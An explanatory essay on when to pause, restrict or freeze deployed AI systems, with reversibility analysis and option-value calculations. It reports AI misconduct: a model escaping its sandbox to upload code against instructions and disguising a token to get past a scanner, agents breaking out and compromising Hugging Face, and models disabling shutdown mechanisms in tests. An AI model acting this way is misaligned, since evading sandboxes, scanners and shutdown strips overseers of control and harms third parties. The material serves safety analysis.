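# Pausing, restricting and freezing deployed AI systems: when to act early and how to keep the action reversible

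## What can be changed after an AI system is in use

After people have begun to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the company that runs it can still take it offline, limit what it does and for whom, or halt further changes to the model inside it. Governments sometimes order such steps. These powers matter because tests before release miss some problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until the system is released.

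### Weights, access and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the final weights determine how the model behaves.

A model needs other software before people can use it. ChatGPT, an example from Bengio and colleagues, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. A deployed system is all of these parts in use together, and its operator can change much of it, such as a filter, a permission or an hourly limit, without changing any model's weights.

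An AI system's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When a chatbot uses a name that a user gave it the day before, it retrieves the name from stored text, and its weights have not changed. Developers change the weights between versions, in separate rounds of training, but publish little about how often.

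Who can intervene depends first on where the model's weights are stored. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can cut off users by no longer answering their requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting machines, recounts how the AI company Anthropic withdrew two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every user in June 2026 and then restored access in stages, ending on July 1. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model this way, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to copy and run. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible because the copies can't be recalled.

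Deployment includes a developer's use of models inside its own company, even models that no outsider has used. An internal system with access to company networks can also do damage.

The last distinction is between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot returns text, which a person reads before deciding whether to act on it. An agent edits files, runs commands, uses websites and hands work to other agents as it carries out multi-step tasks. It does this with little supervision, so it has usually taken a bad step before anyone notices.

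### Three interventions on one coding agent

Suppose a company hosts a coding agent, and a customer has allowed it to change one repository (a shared store of a program's files). The company sees in its logs that the agent found a password in a settings file and used it to change a second repository, which nobody had allowed it to change.

The bluntest response is a deployment pause, which takes a system out of use, for some or all users, while the developer decides whether it comes back. The company stops answering the agent's requests, and every session halts where it is because the agent needs the model for each new step. The changes in the second repository remain, the password still works, and any program the agent started on the customer's own machines keeps running. Perez points out that agents act through tools, credentials and cloud services that many parties control, so stopping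 the activity in one place may leave it running in another. Turning the agent back on is easy because its weights have not changed, but resuming the half-finished tasks may be harder.

A capability restriction leaves the system in use but limits what it can do, for whom, or how often. The company could let the agent read code and propose changes but no longer make them, or reserve write access for customers who have cleared stray passwords out of their files. Most programmers keep working, and the company can restore permissions one at a time. But the model still has the same tendency, so a good deal depends on how well the restriction holds.

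A weight freeze stops any further change to a system's weights, whether or not the system stays in use. (Developers also call weights frozen in the routine sense described above, when a model does not learn while it serves users.) Freezing the coding agent's weights would have no visible effect at first. The agent would keep working with the same fault and the same access, and the freeze would block the next version, including any repair that needs retraining. A freeze alone is therefore the wrong measure for an agent that oversteps its permissions today. It would do more for an agent that learned on the job. An article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical example, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, so that after six months people are using a different model from the one evaluators tested. Freezing CodeBot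 would stop this drift and keep the model unchanged for investigators, and learning could resume once the freeze was lifted. According to the article, continual learning at scale was still some way off for the leading models as of January 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case close to the invented one. It involved a model, in limited internal use, that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the internal messaging service Slack. The model instead followed the contest's own instructions, which ask entrants to submit their work on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness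 in the sandbox and then uploaded its entry. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program ran.

By its own account, OpenAI paused internal access, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews an entire session and can suspend it. OpenAI says that when staff checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

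Access was restored, and the model returned with better controls, but the upload could not be undone. Although OpenAI closed it quickly, other entrants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. By luck, the leaked idea was only a harmless trick for training small models. If the model had leaked a stolen password or a working cyberattack, the pause could not have undone that either.

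### The deployment corrections toolkit

Each of the three broad types of intervention gives a developer many narrower options. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out what appears to be the first systematic public list of these options, having found "very little public work" on intervening after release. They drew heavily on an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues, but their aim was new. They wanted developers to be able to choose a response that fits the danger, up to full shutdown.

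| Group | Measures that O'Brien and colleagues list |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; admit only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts users send, the calls the model makes to other software, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Shorten the text the model can handle at once; reset sessions; stop customers from fine-tuning (retraining) it; filter its outputs; train a dangerous capability out of it; restrict how many users one running copy deals with; restrict its autonomy |
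| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions; restrict its access to tools |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market; cut the power to the machines that run it; decommission it, which can include destroying its data; bar its return until an independent review approves |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which makes self-prompting agents practical for the first time. Some customers use the agents against a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, whom it had approved beforehand. Several months later, once the culprits have been identified and more tracking is in place, it raises the cap again. The model's weights stay the same throughout,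 and service to the safety-critical customers is never interrupted.

A developer can aim measures at particular users only if it knows who its users are. Anthropic withdrew the two models from all users in June 2026 because, Perez writes, the US government had told it to bar foreign nationals and it could not separate its users by nationality. A developer can't really use a fine-grained measure at short notice unless it has been built in advance.

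The list does not include a weight freeze. The closest entries are the limit on customers' fine-tuning and the bar on a model's return before review. Training a capability out of the model requires changing its weights, which a freeze forbids. Some forms of shutdown are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can reconnect the power in an afternoon, but it cannot restore the model if it has destroyed every copy of the weights.

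O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to hosted models and called the restrictions largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download. They also wrote before agents were in wide use. Their entries on autonomy and tools and their hypothetical cases include agents, but most of the restrictions they list apply to model access. Someone who cuts off an agent's access mid-task still has to deal with the unfinished task.

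*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes six ways to interrupt an agent at work: pause, modify, escalate to a human, narrow, defer and roll back. Rolling back is the most demanding, because the software around the agent must save the agent's state at intervals and record everything the agent does to the outside world. A rollback can then return the agent to an earlier state and run a compensating action for each recorded step that has one. For example, a file that the agent should not have created can be deleted, but a sent email has no compensating action. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore advises identifying the irreversible actions before switching on a new configuration of an agent, and placing stricter controls on them.

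Controlling access is still the last resort on hosted platforms. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, gives a shorter list of measures than the 2023 list: slowing the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring a model version, and terminating the platform. According to the survey, four vendors offer this kind of control, all only in part.

### Pausing use and pausing training

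Much of the public argument about pausing AI concerns the training of new models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the development of new capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Perez observes that such proposals leave open how to stop a system already in use. If a coding agent is using a stray password today, a pause in training delays its successor but does not stop the agent itself. A deployment pause does stop it, and can do so while the successor's training continues.

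OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets separate requirements for deployment and development. A model that reaches the "High" level cannot be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused both internal use and training of some models within weeks. In July, agents it was testing had broken out of their sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to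 decide what could resume. The statement, dated August 18, also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, for the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Training and use overlap more than the terms suggest. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and work with tools, much as a deployed agent does, so it can cause harm in the outside world before deployment. OpenAI had counted such training among its highest-risk work for this reason. When a model in training can act on the world, pausing training both delays the next model and stops a working agent.

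### Acting before the evidence is complete

Whoever runs a system can make two kinds of error. A false stop is an intervention on a sound system, and a missed stop is a failure to intervene on a faulty one. After a false stop on a hosted model, the developer can always turn the service back on, but customers may not return. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications that others have built on a model and drive their users to competitors, and that in some industries the disruption could lead to deaths. Earlier shutdowns were easier because little had come to depend on the systems. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is part of many other products.

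Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is more complicated for a system already running, because much of the evidence comes from its use. The developer learns more about a fault with each week of use, but the damage can also grow and customers can come to rely more on the system. A problem is correctable while someone can still find it, stop it and repair it without excessive expense or disruption, and that period can end before anyone has proof that the problem exists. The question is therefore when to act on incomplete evidence, given that both acting and waiting may be hard to undo.

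## Which harms and which interventions can be undone

An operator that finds a fault in a deployed system needs to estimate separately how much of the harm anyone could repair and how much would be permanently lost if it intervened and later changed its mind. The two estimates often differ. OpenAI could lift the pause on its long-running model with little loss, but it could not take back the GitHub upload. A court service that suspends a faulty risk-scoring program may have the opposite problem, because it can recalculate the scores in an afternoon but the suspension disrupts its work for months.

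If the harm is permanent and the intervention is easy to lift, wrongly leaving the system running does far more damage than wrongly stopping it, so fairly weak evidence may justify acting. If the intervention itself would do the lasting damage, the operator has reason to investigate further before acting.

### Degrees of reversibility

In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) asks how much of an act's effect would remain if the people responsible came to regret it and changed course. This is more useful than asking whether an act is literally irreversible, since every act is: nobody can make it the case that it never happened. The answer is a matter of degree, and it depends on whether the effect fades once nobody sustains it and on how much of it those people could actively reverse.

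MichaelA expects the effects of interventions to be undone mostly by fading, rather than by deliberate reversal. His main example is a campaign to raise an issue with politicians, who will probably forget it when the campaign stops but are hard to talk out of an interest. Software is different because engineers routinely reverse things, by cancelling passwords or restoring files from a backup, and a security hole doesn't go away when people stop thinking about it.

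An effect can also fade because it would eventually have happened anyway. If a developer publishes a model that is useful for cyberattacks, and a rival would have published an equally capable one six months later, most of the danger the developer added falls within those six months, even though copies of its model last indefinitely. This reasoning depends on a forecast of what the rival would have done, and it becomes a problem when every developer relies on it.

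Active reversal takes time and effort, and the burden may fall on someone other than the operator. Suppose a scoring program has misjudged 5,000 defendants. If the courts can rehear 20 cases a day, they need 250 working days to rehear them all, and they can't give back any time people have already spent in jail. It would be misleading to call this harm "reversible", even though every wrong score can be corrected.

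The same tests apply to interventions. Some customers gradually return after a pause, which recovers part of the loss, but those who have rebuilt a product around a competitor's model have little reason to switch back.

### Four cases

| Case | Can anyone repair the harm? | Can the operator lift the intervention without lasting loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that flatters its users | Mostly. The influence fades for many people, but some will have acted on bad advice | Yes. The developer can switch between stored versions |
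| An agent holding live credentials | It depends on what the agent has done. A password can be replaced; leaked data stays leaked | Mostly. Access returns at once, though half-finished tasks may need repair by hand |
| A published set of weights | Hardly at all, because copies remain in circulation | Yes, if the intervention is to withhold the weights, since the developer can publish later. Removing the download page afterwards achieves much less |
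| A scoring system that courts rely on | In part, case by case. Nobody can return time spent in jail | Often not. Courts must decide cases some other way meanwhile, and many of those rulings will stand |

An operator can easily reverse a chatbot update. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The rollback ended exposure to the update but could not repair injuries users had already suffered, which can be permanent for a few people even when the harm fades for nearly everyone else.

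With the agent, speed matters most. Perez notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI was best placed to switch off the agents, but it first had to find out that they were responsible. For an agent of this kind, cancelling its credentials is a better first move than debating whether to withdraw the whole model, because the owner can issue new credentials in minutes and the agent loses the access it could use to do permanent damage.

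Courts already use scoring systems, though mostly simple statistical ones. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not decide the sentence. In 2017, New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a system in which judges consider a risk score when deciding whether to release or detain a defendant. Switching off the score would not bring back cash bail, because the state had mostly abandoned it.

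A fault that is correctable at first can become uncorrectable if copies of the system spread, people come to depend on it, or it obstructs the correction.

### Copies spread

Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that the company could not take back. When they wrote, the model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

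The developer of a released open-weight model still has a few options. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends halting downloads, which slows the spread, and publishing a safer replacement, which may draw users away from the old model. Neither helps much against someone who already has the dangerous version and wants to use it.

Other controls also weaken once the weights are public. A user can switch off a filter that the developer supplies with the model. Licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people need only minutes and a few dozen training examples to undo current methods of training a model to refuse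 harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable their safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The better defences are built in before a model is published. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing dangerous material from the training data could make a model more than ten times as resistant to malicious retraining as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole technical fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but less well for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Even a perfect filter would protect only future models,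 because it can't change copies already released.

Developers therefore have to correct most problems before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, retraining the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and published it. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed then appeared. Transformer objects that the baseline for this comparison shifts as new models come out, and that the company sets it without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

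DeepSeek, a Chinese company that owes much of its popularity to open weights, published conditions of its own on December 3, 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, so a mediocre overall ranking does not excuse a dangerous skill. Inc. Russia gives the three levels:

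- L1 models are weaker in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek may publish them after the prescribed checks.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight models but remain behind the leading closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may publish them in stages.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed systems in at least one of the areas. DeepSeek may publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient margin below its "red lines". Failing that, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities.

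DeepSeek tests models whose weights it may release without its online service's safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them that way. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that approving a model for the website or for paid access through other software does not approve the release of its weights. DeepSeek can therefore sell access to a model while withholding its weights, though it has not yet named any model it will keep closed.

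The separation is sensible because a mistake with a hosted model is much easier to correct. The levels are less reassuring because they rest on the argument that a release adds little danger if something equally capable is already available. A model's level therefore depends on what competitors have released. If one careless company publishes a dangerous model, a model that would have been L2 the day before may count as L1. The new release may add little danger by itself, but the rule doesn't protect against a series of such releases by different companies. Requiring a margin below fixed red lines would protect better, but that requirement applies to L3.

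Withholding a model also means giving up benefits. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Whoever is right, a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Releasing it in stages also lets the developer learn something from its use before the final stage.

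### People come to depend on the system

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu, it learned how strongly users could depend on a model. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its manner and described its removal as a loss. Within about a day the company promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and did so within the week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on in their work.

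This was a product change, and OpenAI had not told users that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep. A company with a grave safety reason might have held out longer. But OpenAI retreated even though the weights were intact, a newer model was immediately available, and outside developers could still use GPT-4o through the paid API. A company acting on an uncertain safety concern could easily do the same.

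On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it carried out the plan. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had used complaints from people who liked GPT-4o to improve the personality of later models. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent is still hundreds of thousands of people, presumably including some of the most attached. But most users had moved on, so dependence on the model had weakened over those six months.

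Companies that rely on a model may find it harder to switch than a person picking a model from a menu. Inc. Russia notes that the permissive licence of DeepSeek's R1 let businesses run the model on their own machines and let cloud companies offer it independently of DeepSeek. This protects those businesses from a sudden withdrawal by the developer, but it also means DeepSeek could not withdraw a faulty R1 from them.

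Courts would find it even harder to stop using an AI scoring system. A defendant can't choose another system, and a judge may have no time to replace the score with a full assessment. As the staff who once made those assessments leave, suspending the system goes from inconvenient in the first year to close to impossible in the tenth.

### The system resists

A system might also obstruct its own correction. Theorists studied this possibility well before anyone observed it in language models.

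*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose it believes the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the human allows only good actions. The robot does best by waiting because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

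In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of U. The advantage disappears when the robot is certain, and it can become a disadvantage when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, and the human chooses wrongly one time in twenty. Acting at once is then worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4, so the robot does better by its own estimate if it bypasses the switch. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) adds that programmers' errors in describing the possible human goals can remove the incentive to obey. In this game, a system that is confident and wrong therefore has the least reason to defer.

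Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) examines how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, never tries to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems showing that this is hard, because agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

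Suppose an agent consistently ranks any two outcomes or counts them as exactly equal, and prefers earning 11 to earning 10 if it keeps running. It cannot be indifferent between shutdown and both of these outcomes. If it counts shutdown as equal to earning 10, it must prefer earning 11 to shutdown, so it has a reason to block the shutdown button whenever 11 is available. If it counts shutdown as equal to earning 11, it must prefer shutdown to earning 10, so it sometimes has a reason to press the button itself. The problem is worse with a more patient agent, which cares more about distant rewards and will give up more now to control the button. Thornley suggests dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. If it neither prefers a longer or shorter run nor counts them as equal, adding a small reward to one of them would not make it start to care about the button.

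It is unclear how far language models resemble these idealised agents, so experiments are useful. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials for *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave each model simple mathematics problems on a simulated computer and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model could accept this or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Several leading models sometimes interfered even when told not to, and some interfered in up to 97 percent of trials under a given set of instructions. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

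The rates varied widely between models. Blaze Media's *OpenAI sabotaged commands to prevent itself from being shut off* (2025) reports that in Palisade's first tests, three OpenAI models told to allow shutdown interfered in 12, 7 and 1 of 100 runs, while Claude, Gemini and Grok complied every time. Without that instruction, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9. Critics objected that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow shutdown. Palisade accepted the point, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI nie słucha ludzi, którzy chcą ją wyłączyć. Zaskakujące wyniki testów*, and the later study used clearer instructions. The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'* also reports the objection that such artificial settings may not reflect how models behave in practice.

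Wording appeared to matter when Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 with a similar series of mathematics problems. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that the model disabled the shutdown mechanism in 39 percent of trials after only a warning, and in 2.56 percent when told to allow shutdown. (One trial in 39 is 2.56 percent, so the sample may have been small.) The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model obeyed explicit instructions to allow shutdown better than earlier V4 versions did, but often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

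The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no fixed goal of staying on. Palisade's models, too, often gave finishing the task as their reason. That is mildly good news because clearer instructions are an easy fix, but they are not a dependable one, given how often some of Palisade's models disobeyed an explicit order. In another of Fangcun's tests, the DeepSeek model stopped a different agent's program to free memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

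In these experiments, the off switch was inside an environment that the model could alter. A developer can stop a hosted model without such a switch, by no longer answering requests to it. The results are therefore evidence that a stop can fail when an agent can reach it, but they don't show that developers have lost the ability to turn off their models. Palisade judged in 2025 that models were not yet capable enough to meaningfully threaten human control, partly because they struggled with research that takes more than a few hours. The events at Hugging Face make that judgment less reassuring. Perez recounts that some 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, set up a message board, and about 700 of them compromised the company's systems. No one has established that they were resisting shutdown, but they got past barriers that OpenAI was relying on to contain them.

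### Does "harder to correct" mean "act early"?

Özcan and colleagues argue that governments should require assurances of safety for powerful open releases while they can still intervene, because waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. People make similar arguments for acting early on dependence and resistance, since correction gets harder with time. These arguments hold only if the means of correction won't improve faster than the problem grows.

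Suppose 1,000 products contain a faulty model and the number grows by 10 percent a month. After a year, about 3,140 products contain it. If better tools cut the cost of each replacement by 5 percent a month, the whole repair will then cost about 70 percent more than at the start. If they cut it by 15 percent a month, the repair will cost less than half as much, so the operator saves money on the repair by waiting. MichaelA likewise argues that delay can be better than acting now only if the decision will be better informed later or the action itself will have become more worthwhile.

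The repair bill doesn't include the damage the faulty model does during the year, some of which may be permanent. The better tools must also reach the products already in use.

For open weights, that last condition usually fails. Research on filtering and tamper resistance may make future models safer to publish, but it doesn't change copies that have already been released. There is therefore a strong argument for acting early by withholding the weights while the research continues. Other defences could still improve, for instance if hospitals fixed their software faster than attackers learned to exploit it, but a developer should have evidence of that before relying on it.

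Waiting can also make a model easier to remove, as it did with GPT-4o. By February 2026, OpenAI had better replacements than in August 2025, and most users had already left. But if the model was harming people, the easier removal has to be weighed against the harm from six more months of use. Restricting the model in the meantime, for example by closing it to new users, might have reduced any harm without abruptly cutting off attached users.

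The evidence on resistance is less clear. DeepSeek's newer model obeyed shutdown instructions better than its predecessors, so models may be becoming easier to correct. But the model appeared to be aware of the test, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain, and agents are gaining more access to the outside world. Operators don't need to know which trend is faster before moving the off switch out of an agent's reach, because the change takes little effort and the agent can stay in use.

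Institutions can prepare for dependence on an AI system in a similar way. A court service that adopts a scoring system can have some staff decide a share of cases without it every month, so that they stay practised. This costs money every year, even if the system never fails. If it fails after ten years, judges will have another way to decide cases the next day.

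## Whether to act now or wait: calculating the value of keeping options open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A court service pays for this when it keeps its staff practised. Economists worked out how to calculate option value for forests and factories. An operator that suspects a fault in a deployed system can use the same method to decide whether to pause it now or leave it running while more evidence comes in.

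### Forests and factories

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), asked when it makes sense to develop wild land that nobody can restore afterwards. Preserving the land leaves the option to develop it later, which is an advantage if people will know better by then what the land is worth.

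The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest whose genetic information may turn out to be precious or nearly worthless. Keeping the forest forever brings 320 if the information is precious and 60 if it isn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later brings 140 either way. If both outcomes are equally likely, committing today to keep the forest forever brings 190 on average. Waiting to find out brings an average of 230, because the owner can keep the forest if the information is precious (320) and clear it if it isn't (140). The additional 40 is the option value. Clearing the forest today therefore makes sense only if it brings more than 230, whereas an ordinary comparison of averages would approve it at anything above 190.

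Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If A and B are what the two later choices turn out to be worth, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Someone who learns which case is true before choosing can pick the better option in each case and expect the average value of those picks, while someone who must choose without knowing can expect only the higher of the two options' average values. The difference is never negative, because the first person can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if nothing will be learned, because the forest's owner would face the same averages next year and make the same choice.

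Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and will make one item a year forever. The item sells for 100 today, and from next year it will sell for either 150 or 50, with even odds. At 10 percent interest, a factory built today is worth 1,100 on average, so building it now makes an average profit of 100. If the company waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen. It then makes 650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about 295 today. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable.

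McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that on reasonable assumptions waiting is valuable enough that a company should hold off until a project's benefits are twice its cost. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project, which is closer to withdrawing an AI system permanently.

Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions are formally equivalent. Postponing a choice helps only if the person learns something in the meantime, and learning helps only if the person is still free to choose. The OECD cites later work by Traeger (2014) that found the two versions distinct but related. Neither version assumes that anyone dislikes risk, so even a company that cares only about averages gains from keeping its options open. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that the option value cannot exceed the value of the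 information in the whole decision. He notes that some of his conclusions change when the choice is how much to develop instead of all or nothing.

Waiting is harder to define when an AI system is already in use. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle that involves paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The owner of a forest can do this by leaving it alone. But the status quo for a deployed system is that it keeps running, and leaving it alone allows any harm to continue, so the operator may have to act to keep the choice open.

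### An invented example: pausing for a month

In this invented example, a system earns its operator 10 a month and has a 5 percent chance of having a fault that would cause a single loss of 400. The operator can pause the system for a month to investigate. This costs 12 (10 in lost earnings and 2 to restart), and the investigation finds the fault, if there is one, 80 percent of the time. The operator looks two months ahead.

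| Choice | No fault (95%) | Fault that a pause would find (4%) | Fault that a pause would miss (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 20 | −380 | −380 | 0 |
| Withdraw for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause for a month, then run | 8 | 8 | −392 | 4 |

Running the system and withdrawing it have the same average result, so an operator that considered only these two would have no reason to prefer either. Pausing has a better average result than both. It gives a worse result than running if the system is sound, but it turns most of the disasters into small gains.

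The 4 comes entirely from what the operator learns. If the investigation could not reveal anything, restarting the system after the pause would bring an average of −12, so the operator would do better to leave it off and get 0. Adding a separate bonus for flexibility would count its value twice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agree with an earlier critic that option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate input to it.

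The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the chance of a fault and L the loss it would cause. While the system runs, monitoring may catch the fault before it does damage, with chance m. If the damage does happen, people may be able to repair a share r of it. The average lasting loss from running is therefore p × (1 − m) × (1 − r) × L. If a pause finds the fault with chance q, it removes that proportion of the loss. An operator should pause if this saving is greater than the cost of pausing, c:

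**p × q × (1 − m) × (1 − r) × L > c**

In the example, monitoring catches nothing and nobody can repair the damage, so m and r are both zero. The saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 = 16, against a cost of 12. If monitoring would catch half of all faults in time, or people could repair half of the damage, the saving falls to 8 and the operator should leave the system running. Monitoring that caught just over a quarter of faults would be enough to change the decision.

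A longer horizon doesn't change the comparison between pausing and running, because both earn 10 in every later month. It does make permanent withdrawal worse relative to both, since withdrawal earns nothing.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The operator can repair any fault it finds at no further cost. If it had to withdraw the system instead, the pause would bring 3.68 on average, so little depends on this.
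- The investigation never condemns a sound system. If it often did, the operator would lose earnings that the rule leaves out.
- A fault that the pause misses is just as likely to cause its loss afterwards. If the danger comes from each month of use, a month off also prevents some harm directly.
- Monitoring and investigation fail independently. This is optimistic, since a well-hidden fault may escape both. Suppose monitoring catches half of all faults, and every fault that the investigation misses is one that monitoring also misses. The pause then saves 6 instead of 8.
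- L includes harm to everyone. If the operator would bear only a quarter of the 400, a pause would save it 4 at a cost of 12, and it would have a financial reason to keep running a system that it ought to pause.

The rule also compares only two options, pausing now and never pausing, whereas in models of the best time to slow down, the date can also vary.

### The premises of the argument for acting early

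The argument for early reversible action makes five claims:

1. The system may do harm that nobody can fully repair.
2. The operator can undo a pause at a bearable cost.
3. The pause will reveal something that continued use would reveal too late.
4. The operator will act on what it learns.
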